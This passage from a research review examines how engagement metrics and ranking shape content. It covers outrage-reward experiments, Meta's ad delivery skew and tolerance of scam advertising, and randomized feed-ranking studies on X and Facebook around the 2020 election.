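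Two experiments with 120 people each addressed that problem. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice got. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes. Among people whose network had looked calm, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each choice. Among those whose network had looked outraged, the odds rose by only 4%, but they had already learned most of this preference from other people's tweets and favoured outrage by about five to one from their first choice.

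In the second experiment, participants earned more likes for posting in whichever style their network used. Those rewarded for neutral tweets learned to post them slightly faster than others learned to post outraged ones. Participants in both experiments had an incentive to collect likes, so the results show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not how much they want to.

An extra 2–3% on one day would build up only if the user retained what they had learned and the rewards kept exceeding their expectations. Feedback had less influence on people who had been tweeting for longer and on people in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common.

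Later studies of related behaviour disagree. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) examined 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives, to see what happened after someone's hateful messages received more upvotes than usual for that person.

| Period after the upvotes | Hate in the person's posts | Hate in the person's comments |
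|---|---|---|
| Next message | Less | Less |
| Next week | More | More |
| Next month | No clear change | No clear change |
| Next three months | No clear change | Less |
| Next six months | No clear change | Less |

People often write again before most of the upvotes have arrived, which Markowitz and Taylor suggest may explain the first row, but this cannot explain the last two. The associations are also very small, and the study used a list of slurs to identify hate. When GPT-4o rated a sample for hatefulness on a six-point scale, the flagged messages averaged only 2.4 and the others 1.5. Among the earlier studies that Markowitz and Taylor review, a study of the social network Gab found no link between likes and later toxicity, a study of X found that likes preceded more hateful posts, and another found that US politicians became less civil after their uncivil tweets did well.

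In a randomised experiment on 4.9 million users, Twitter ranked some users' tweets higher for two weeks. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) analysed the experiment in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* and found that the extra engagement led people to post more and spend more time on the site. One additional like, reply or retweet added about 8.4 seconds of use over two weeks for the average user, but more than two minutes for the most responsive 1%. A small group may therefore account for most of the change in behaviour, and a feed could change noticeably while most of its users behaved as before. The study counted posts but did not examine their tone.

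Mummalaneni and colleagues also point out that if Twitter had boosted everyone equally, the order of tweets would have stayed the same. Attention in a ranked feed is relative, so one person's gain comes partly at the expense of others.

What people learn depends on who gives the rewards. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) compared Reddit users who received positive feedback with similar users who did not. The users who received feedback posted slightly more often, their posts scored 57% higher, and moderators removed slightly fewer of them. The study matched users rather than randomly assigning them, and a Reddit score is itself a form of approval, but the drop in removals suggests that the communities were teaching people to follow their rules.

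### Whether rivalry itself worsens conduct

Whether rivals make people behave worse is a separate question, which economists have tested most famously with mice.

In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech had people choose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. The instructions, translated in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), described a healthy young mouse with about two years to live. Some participants decided alone. Others traded in a market, in pairs or in a larger group, and the mouse died if they made a deal. In a summary quoted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013), Falk and Szech report that people were substantially more willing to kill the mouse in both kinds of market than on their own. The price of a mouse's life also fell sharply in the larger market. But a buyer and seller bargaining in a pair have no rivals, so competition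 cannot explain why the pairs were more willing to kill.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) obtained the same main result in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* but disputed its cause. They added treatments that separated trading from repetition and concluded that people's restraint weakened because they played repeatedly, whether or not they were in a market. Breyer and Weimann (2015) argue in *Of morals, markets and mice* that the original results, if anything, point in the opposite direction. If repetition is the cause, a publisher without competitors might be no safer, since its editors face the same temptation every day.

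To avoid relying on a single design, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each devise an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments. In one experiment, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence per answer. Those in the competitive version could earn another 70 pence by reporting a higher score than a rival. In another, participants positioned sliders on a screen, with or without a prize for the fastest, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

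On average, competition made conduct worse by 0.085 standard deviations. If behaviour is normally distributed, a random person from the control groups would behave better than a random competitor about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The average effect was slightly smaller after excluding four experiments in which the two groups had dropped out at different rates. The half of the designs that the teams had rated best showed no clear effect.

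Results varied across the experimental designs far more than chance would explain. Given the spread Huber and colleagues estimate, competition would improve conduct in about three designs out of ten and worsen it by more than 0.2 standard deviations in about a quarter. A team running only one experiment could have found anything from a fairly large harm (−0.48) to a moderate benefit (+0.31), and the same caution applies to the experiments on mice.

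Feeds most resemble the 26 designs in which a person's moral choice affected their chance of winning. Their results did not clearly differ from those of the other 19, though a comparison of so few designs could easily miss a real difference. The stakes were also small, and the participants were strangers who met once.

These experiments measure whether competition changes how people behave, but not which people it rewards. Suppose a fifth of publishers write misleading headlines, and a misleading headline always beats an honest one. If headlines compete in pairs and readers see only the winners, 36% of the headlines they see will be misleading. If five compete at a time, 67% will be, even though no publisher has become less honest. Competition can therefore have a small average effect on morals and a large effect on what people read.

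But "always" is a strong assumption. If a misleading headline's only advantage were the one that an extra negative word gave headlines at Upworthy, it would win about 55% of its contests with honest headlines, and competition in pairs would raise the misleading share from 20% to about 21.5%. Raising the share much further would take many rounds in which publishers adjusted to whatever had won. That kind of adjustment is much better documented than any general tendency of competition to corrupt people.

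## Advertising systems: what advertisers tune and what gets delivered

A publisher has to find out which headlines perform best and then write more like them. An advertiser on a large platform can leave much of this work to the platform's software, which predicts who will respond, bids for ad space and moves money to the most successful version of the ad.

### One campaign, step by step

Suppose a small company wants to sell herbal sleeping pills on Facebook.

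1. The company picks a goal. In 2019, according to *Discrimination through optimization*, Facebook offered three kinds: being seen, getting clicks or other engagement, and making sales. The company picks sales.
2. It sets a budget, describes the audience it wants and uploads two ads with different headlines.
3. Facebook checks the ads against its rules, and its software predicts how likely each person in the audience is to buy.
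4. When one of those people has a free ad slot, an auction favours ads with high bids and a high predicted response. The platform usually does the bidding, and the company sets only the budget.
5. Facebook reports views, clicks and sales while the ads are running.
6. The company drops the weaker ad, writes new versions of the stronger one and starts again.

The results might look like this:

| | "May help you fall asleep sooner" | "Sleep all night from day one" |
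|---|---|---|
| People who saw the ad | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who bought | 20 | 30 |
| Buyers who were glad they bought | 16 | 12 |

In these invented figures, the second ad gets the rest of the budget because it sells more pills, even though it disappoints 18 people and the first ad disappoints only four. The company replaced the users' interest with its own sales figure in step 1, when it told Facebook to look for sales. Subtracting returns from sales could make the first ad win by 16 to 12, but a company that gives no refunds has no returns to subtract.

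### What the platform's own models tune

In November 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz ran a small ad campaign to test Meta's rules. His ads asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ feature then offered ten variants with new text and new AI-generated pictures of people. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes the account.

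Meta suggested running all ten so its software could test them and spend the budget on whichever did best. Horwitz declined because some of the claims were false. The original ads still reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries, including one from a man who had been up all night looking for work.

The software turned Horwitz's question into a promise. The test shows that an ad can become more misleading without the advertiser writing anything false. It cannot show that the variants would have attracted more people, because they never ran. The platform now supplies the variants as well as choosing among them, and the advertiser needs to supply little more than a metric and a budget.

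Testing more versions of an ad makes selection stronger. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that the company would be able to generate "4,000 different versions of your creative" and test them. If the versions' appeal is normally distributed, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 4,000 about 3.6. Anything that adds to appeal, including exaggeration, will tend to be more extreme in the winning version.

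Meta's models also control the auction. They set every part of an ad's score, including the bid, and advertisers cannot see the values, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

Ad delivery models start predicting before anyone has responded to an ad. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and four co-authors ran ads with pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women, but made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square. When the researchers targeted all US users, the audience was about 58% men for the ads with hidden "male" pictures and 44% for those with hidden "female" pictures. Users could not have caused that difference, because the ads looked identical to them.

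### Job and housing ads

The same researchers tested whether such predictions would skew the audience for ads that matter more. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, most with a budget of $20 a day. For the main test, they advertised 11 kinds of job, using five different pictures for each. These ads all ran for 24 hours with the same budget and target audience.

Facebook told advertisers the sex of the people an ad reached, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, and inferred each person's race from the region where Facebook showed the ad. About a tenth of the people reached were outside those regions, so the researchers could not classify them.

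| Ad | Audience that Facebook chose |
|---|---|
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Janitor | More than 65% women, more than 75% Black |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Homes to rent or buy | Between 51% and 72% Black, depending on the ad |

The audience for a generic ad that linked to Google was about 72% Black, a higher proportion than for some of the housing ads.

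Competition between advertisers also caused some skew. When the researchers ran one ad at budgets from $1 to $50 a day, the audience went from more than 55% men at the low end to less than 45% at the high end. This is probably because advertisers compete harder to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses those auctions. A monopoly platform that sold space by auction would have the same problem. The job ads, however, had equal budgets and faced the same competing advertisers, so Facebook's predictions were the main cause of the differences between their audiences.

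Neither the researchers nor, presumably, anyone at Facebook wanted to hide lumber jobs from women. The researchers asked for clicks from a mixed audience, and the software directed the ads toward people it predicted would click. Those predictions may have been accurate, but a woman who would have taken the job never learned that she had missed the ad, so she could not complain or leave. This fits the selection argument's claim that harm does not require harmful intent. It is weaker evidence of drift because the test covered only one point in time.

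### Political ads

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, repeated the exercise with $13,700 of political ads. They targeted registered voters in North Carolina with an ad for Bernie Sanders, an ad for Donald Trump and a neutral ad about voting. Democrats made up 69% of the audience for the Sanders ad, 39% for the Trump ad and 47% for the neutral one. When the researchers targeted people who had donated to campaigns, they found no clear difference. They suggest that Facebook may have known too little about the donors to predict their interests.

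Reaching people on the other political side also cost more. In a week-long test with a budget of $100 a day for each ad and audience, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 conservatives on the first day and the Trump ad reached 7,588. Facebook charged $15.39 per thousand views for the Sanders ad and $10.98 for the Trump ad. The researchers limited each ad to one showing per person per week, which forced Facebook to work through the whole audience, and the gap in reach narrowed from 37% on the first day to 18% by the end. A campaign with enough time and money could therefore overcome much of the skew, but a small one might reach mainly its own supporters without knowing it.

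In another test, users saw identical ads linking to the same voter-registration page, but Facebook's software received a copy of a candidate's website when it checked the link. Reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much when that copy was of the Sanders site as when it was of the Trump site. Ali and colleagues could study only their own ads, so these figures do not measure how often real campaigns' messages failed to reach the other party's voters.

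### What a settlement changed

These findings describe the system in 2019. In June 2022, Meta settled a suit that the Justice Department described as its first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, and agreed to build a correction into its delivery of housing ads. Court oversight was to run until June 27, 2026.

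The correction compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but men receive only 40% of the views, the gap is 10%. The software then raises the advertiser's bid for men or lowers it for women. Among housing ads with more than 1,000 views, Meta must keep the gap by sex below 10% for 91.7% of ads and the gap by race below 10% for 81%.

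Imana and colleagues tested the correction from outside Meta. They bought 36 pairs of ads, at $20 an ad, and labelled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switched the correction on. The ads were actually for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses, because running a housing ad without the label would have broken Meta's rules. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, the gap was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate Meta's target from the average of the corrected ads, so those ads may have been further from the target than they appeared, but the correction clearly changed who saw them.

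The correction also reduced the ads' reach by 9.8% on average and raised the advertiser's cost per person reached by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of the ad, even though its delivery was more equal. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an ad's budget, an alternative to Meta's method, reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

The settlement created a new metric that can also diverge from welfare. It counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. It also gives every ad equal weight, however many views it gets. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that a platform could exempt the largest 19% of ads from the racial target and leave 79% of all views uncorrected. They did not find that Meta had done this.

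Meta voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. Without the correction, 60–65% of the users who saw the hair-product ad were Black. That share fell to 43–44% when the ad was labelled as housing, but only to 55–60% when it was labelled as employment or credit. The correction therefore seems to have worked best where a court was checking it, although this comparison involved only one ad and three audiences.

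Job ads remain in dispute in Europe. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, said that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that Meta discriminates by sex when it shows job ads (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). The case followed tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which ran ads for real vacancies with gender-neutral words and pictures.

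### Scam advertising at Meta

Scam advertising differs because Meta's managers knew about it and decided how much to remove. According to internal documents that Horwitz reported on in November 2025, Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

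Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it covered many legitimate ads. He said the company had later arrived at a lower figure but declined to give it. The other two estimates together imply that Meta earned only about $1.30 per thousand views of these ads, roughly a tenth of what Ali and colleagues paid in the United States in 2019. Scammers might mostly advertise in countries where ads cost less, or one of these two estimates might be wrong.

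The documents describe several rules that limited enforcement:

- **Certainty:** Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% sure of fraud.
- **Repeat offences:** Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some of the largest spenders collected more than 500 strikes and stayed.
- **Revenue:** In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

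The 95% rule makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser does as much harm as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place. A mistaken ban can badly hurt an honest business, but Meta also had a financial reason to set a high threshold, because it loses revenue when it bans any advertiser, honest or fraudulent.

Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give this some support. Executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% a year later and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut, of 2.8 percentage points in one year, is almost 19 times the supposed limit, so Meta must have expected either to achieve most of it through other measures or to exceed the limit. But executives still planned for more than a twentieth of revenue to come from prohibited ads in 2027.

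If Meta's software suspected an advertiser of fraud but was less than 95% sure, Meta charged that advertiser more to win an auction. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. These "penalty bids" therefore seem to have reduced the number of scams, but they may also have favored scams that take more from each victim. Suppose a scammer spends $40 on ads for each victim, and the penalty raises this to $60. A scam that takes $50 from each victim now loses money, but one that takes $5,000 is still very profitable. The results Stone described did not include how much victims lost.

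Some of the harm could have grown without anyone choosing it. People who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because Meta's software treated the click as a sign of interest. Once executives had set a pace for reducing scam ads, however, the ones that remained resulted from a decision about revenue, which is willful indifference in Critch and Russell's terms. A November 2024 document said that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk, and that this was almost certainly more than a settlement would cost. Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to.

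### What happened when Meta enforced its rules

Meta's business with Chinese advertisers shows how much difference enforcement could make. In 2024, Meta's staff estimated that 19% of the company's revenue from China came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause its work, according to a document that mentions a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", and later disbanded it. By mid-2025, the share was back to 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure.

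One would expect this pattern if selection favoured scams and only constant correction held them back. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired, described an industry of specialists in China who design banned ads and look for weaknesses in Meta's defences. In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. They proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million, and predicted that this revenue would probably return through other accounts.

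Taiwan's government threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam ad from an advertiser whose identity Meta had not checked. Meta staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, identity checks immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that all its measures together reduced investment scam ads by 96% over a year.

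But the ban led the delivery software to show the blocked ads more often in other countries. If an advertiser had listed several countries and its ads were blocked in one, the software spent the money in the rest, without anyone having to decide to move the scams abroad. Meta's staff noted that the harm would move along with the revenue.

### The lawsuits

On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertising. California's Santa Clara County had filed a similar suit in May. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* (2026), alleges that Meta told the public it was fighting scams while it helped advertisers create and refine scams and find the people most likely to respond. The office's statement relies heavily on the Reuters reports and presents the 10% figure as a fact that Meta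 knew, although it was a projection that Meta disputes.

Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that the state wants penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and an order requiring the company to deal with them. Stone called the suit "unfounded" and said that over the past year Meta had removed more than 159 million scam ads and introduced new tools, such as wider checks on advertisers. In November 2025, he had said that Meta had removed 134 million so far that year. A rising count could mean that Meta is catching a larger share of scam ads or that scammers are submitting more. The number of ads removed also cannot be compared with the 15 billion views a day, because people may see a single ad millions of times.

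The allegation that Meta helped make the ads is important because US law generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. *Discrimination through optimization* suggested in 2019 that a platform might find it harder to present itself as a neutral publisher if it chooses an ad's audience. A platform that also writes the ad would seem to have an even weaker claim to neutrality.

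Courts have not settled whether platforms are liable for fraudulent ads. In June 2026, a US federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudsters' ads on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). By contrast, Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* that a Frankfurt court treated Meta's ad auction and feed ranking as control over content, so the company lost the legal protection given to hosts of other people's material.

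### Meta's stricter rivals

Competition between platforms does not seem to have forced Meta to tolerate scams, because its rivals should have been under the same pressure and were reportedly stricter. Meta's own staff concluded in April 2025 that scammers found it easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google, and Propellerfish reported that TikTok was stricter than Meta with Chinese advertisers. Google announced in 2020 that it would check the identity of all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had checked more than 90% of them. Meta's staff wrote that this was changing what regulators expected of the whole industry, so a rival's conduct added to the pressure for stricter rules.

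Meta estimated that checking every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by having to block some of them. It decided not to run these checks unless the law required them. In the same year, it planned to invest as much as $72 billion, much of it in a race to develop AI, and Zuckerberg assured investors that the advertising business could pay for this. Competition in AI may therefore have made Meta less willing to give up advertising revenue, but the published documents do not establish that link, and a monopolist would also have had a reason to keep the revenue.

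When financial regulators in Hong Kong considered stricter rules, Meta's staff helped draft a voluntary anti-scam charter and coordinated with Google to present a "united front", in the words of one document. The final charter did not require either company to verify financial advertisers. Google said it had signed of its own accord because the charter would benefit its customers.

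## Experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can test a platform's ranking rule by comparing the feed it produces with a simpler one. Most use a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. If someone's ranked feed has angrier posts than their chronological feed at the same moment, the ranking is the likely cause. This comparison measures the current effects of engagement ranking, but not how they developed.

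### Angrier tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made the comparison on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. Many took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 surveys.

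The percentages for political tweets below come from the paper's 2023 version, and the other figures come from its supplement. A tweet counts as hostile if it expresses anger, frustration or hostility towards the political side opposed to its own. For the last two rows, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like the one they were shown, with "yes" scored as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

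| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets that expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets that were hostile | 38% | 46% |
| All tweets that were hostile | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Political tweets from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Political tweets from the other side | 11% | 16% |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | 0.52 | 0.47 |

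The ranking added about one hostile tweet in every 32. An earlier study that Milli and colleagues cite found that people view about 30 tweets in a session, so a typical user would see roughly one more hostile tweet per session. After reading ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations and better about their own by 0.08. They also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but more happiness too.

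The ranking showed people more tweets from their opponents, and the increase was larger than for tweets from their own side.

Twitter's own tests had found that ranking the feed made people spend more time on the site. But participants wanted the tweets in the ranked feed only slightly more than those in a newest-first feed, and they wanted its political tweets less. This is direct evidence that engagement can differ from what people say they want, at least in politics. The gap was small, as political tweets from both feeds scored about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes". The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

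The ranking may have promoted some tweets for reasons that had little to do with engagement. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, filled 1,387 of the roughly 17,300 places in the ranked feeds, or 8%, compared with 151 places in the chronological ones. The next most common account in the ranked feeds, the US president's, had 295. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the allegation is true, that part of the feed reflected the owner's wishes rather than selection by a metric.

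### Replies to disliked posts

People may see more posts they dislike in their feeds because they argue with them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and the researchers compared the ratings with the values users said they held.

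Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ranking tended to promote those that matched less well, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the ranking slightly matched Republicans' values.

The users' behaviour suggests a reason. Users in both parties mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded likes, reposts and replies, but under the 2023 weights a reply can count 27 times as much as a like. If all the other interactions had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the weighted total. Someone who often replied to posts they disagreed with could therefore be shown more of them.

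This explanation needs a better test. It rests on about 65 replies among the 961 actions the researchers recorded from 149 people, and nobody varied the weight on replies to see whether the mismatch changed.

### Seven weeks on X

The feelings people report just after reading a tweet may soon pass. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-lasting effects. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had used the ranked feed before, so some people switched the ranking on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

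| | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

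People who switched the ranking on became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all their answers about policy and political news. If scores on the index are normally distributed, a random person who switched it on would be more conservative than a random person who left it off about 53% of the time. Most of the change was among Republicans and independents.

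Switching the ranking on did not change which party people supported. It also had no clear effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The estimate for the two outcomes combined was −0.004 standard deviations.

Switching the ranking off had no clear effect on any of these attitudes. People who started with the ranked feed outnumbered the others three to one, so the experiment would probably have detected a change of 0.12 in the opposite direction.

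Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people followed. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17% versus 15%), more posts from political activists (27% versus 22%) and far fewer from news outlets (11% versus 27%). Some people who switched the ranking on began to follow conservative activists. Because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, those activists' posts would remain if the person switched back. By the end, posts from conservative accounts made up a share of the chronological feed 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the ranking on than for people who had never used it. People who switched the ranking off mostly kept following the same accounts.

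The table fits this account. After seven weeks, people new to the ranked feed gave much the same answers about Trump and Ukraine as people who had used it all along.

The evidence about following is thin, however. Among people who started with the chronological feed, only 556 let the researchers see whom they followed, and the difference in the last row amounts to about ten people. People who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment were also older and better educated than the rest, among other differences. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality traits, such as a wish to be in control.

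The experiment shows that a ranking can change the opinions of people who have only accepted the default. A shift towards conservative opinions is not in itself a harm, and people's life satisfaction did not clearly change. The experiment cannot show whether the conservative tilt came from ranking for engagement or from the owner's influence. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, years before Musk bought the company.

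### The 2020 election studies

The largest experiments on feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior...*, gave a random group of users chronological feeds and left the others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The academics ran the study with Meta, which could not censor the findings. Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*), though he also called the studies rigorous.

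On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content by almost half but increased content from untrustworthy sources by over two-thirds. People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, but their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not measurably change over three months.

Two related experiments on Facebook also found no measurable change in political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), researchers cut by about a third the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups. In the other experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts. Users then saw less political news and, on some measures, knew less about current events.

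### The dispute over emergency measures

Facebook changed its feed ranking during the study. In early November 2020, it introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures to limit false claims about the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), a letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Guess and colleagues had not taken these measures into account. The measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, so readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from it. The critics estimated that users saw at least 24% less misinformation, according to Courthouse News. *Science* also published an editorial saying that the measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted on Slashdot.

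This rough estimate assumes that the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% for the whole study and didn't affect the chronological feed. Without them, the chronological feed would then have contained about 27% more untrustworthy content than the ranked one, instead of 67% more. To account for the whole difference, the measures would have had to cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 40%. They also began partway through the study, which reduces their average effect. Without the measures, the chronological feed would therefore probably still have been less trustworthy than the ranked one, but by less than the paper implies.

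The letter mainly concerns what people saw, and it gives no evidence that their attitudes would otherwise have changed. But it limits what the null result shows, because for part of the study the researchers compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranking.

### Moving hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only one aspect of a ranked feed, whereas switching to date order changes many at once. As Gauthier and colleagues describe the experiment, a browser extension moved posts up or down in X's ranked feed if they expressed hostility towards the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. This altered affective polarization, which neither the chronological feeds nor the cut in like-minded content had done.

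Researchers ran the experiment without X's involvement, which shows that they can test a new ranking on a real platform without its owner's permission. But they can only rearrange posts that people have already written.

### Why the results differ

The studies of X and Facebook conflict less than they seem to. On Facebook, Guess and colleagues only switched the ranking off, and doing so had no clear effect on attitudes in the X experiment either. If Gauthier and colleagues had recruited only people who already used X's ranked feed, they would have found no clear political effect.

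The studies also measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after each tweet. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events, but none in party loyalty or affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen's summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than deeper political identities. Much of what the Facebook researchers measured was attitudes of this deeper kind. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election* similarly says that short-term changes in a product rarely affect survey measures of stable attitudes.

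The platforms also differed in how much political content they showed. About half the posts in X's ranked feed were political, whereas politics and news made up a small part of what people saw on Facebook. A new ranking on Facebook therefore had less political material to rearrange.

The Facebook study lasted longer than the one on X, so its length cannot explain why it found less. But three months is still a short time in which to measure a slow change. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. Feeds cannot have caused all of that rise, which began long before Facebook existed, but even if they had, at a steady rate, three months' worth would be less than 0.007 standard deviations. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.03 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed an effect that would matter over a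 decade.

Showing posts in date order may also have had effects that offset each other. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content. If the reduction made people less hostile and the increases made them more hostile, average hostility could stay the same. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by moving only the posts they suspected of doing harm.

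All the experiments on individual feeds probably miss part of the ranking's effect. When one person switches to date order, the people they follow still write for an audience that mostly sees ranked posts. If publishers and users have learned to be more provocative because the ranking rewards it, their provocative posts also appear in the chronological feed, and the comparison understates the ranking's effect. Removing the ranking for everyone might change what people post, but an experiment on a few thousand scattered users cannot show this.

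### What a platform loses by changing its ranking

These researchers measured how much use a platform gains or loses when its ranking rule changes, and competition would act on that difference. They compared rules that already existed or that they had designed themselves. None of them observed competition changing a rule over time.

Iyer reports that people who received chronological feeds in the 2020 study spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, or about 2.2 and 5.6 extra hours over the study. A platform that gave up its ranking while its rivals kept theirs could therefore expect to lose some of its users' time to them. On X, the effect on use was smaller. Switching the ranking on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, and switching it off lowered the index by 0.06, a change small enough to be due to chance.

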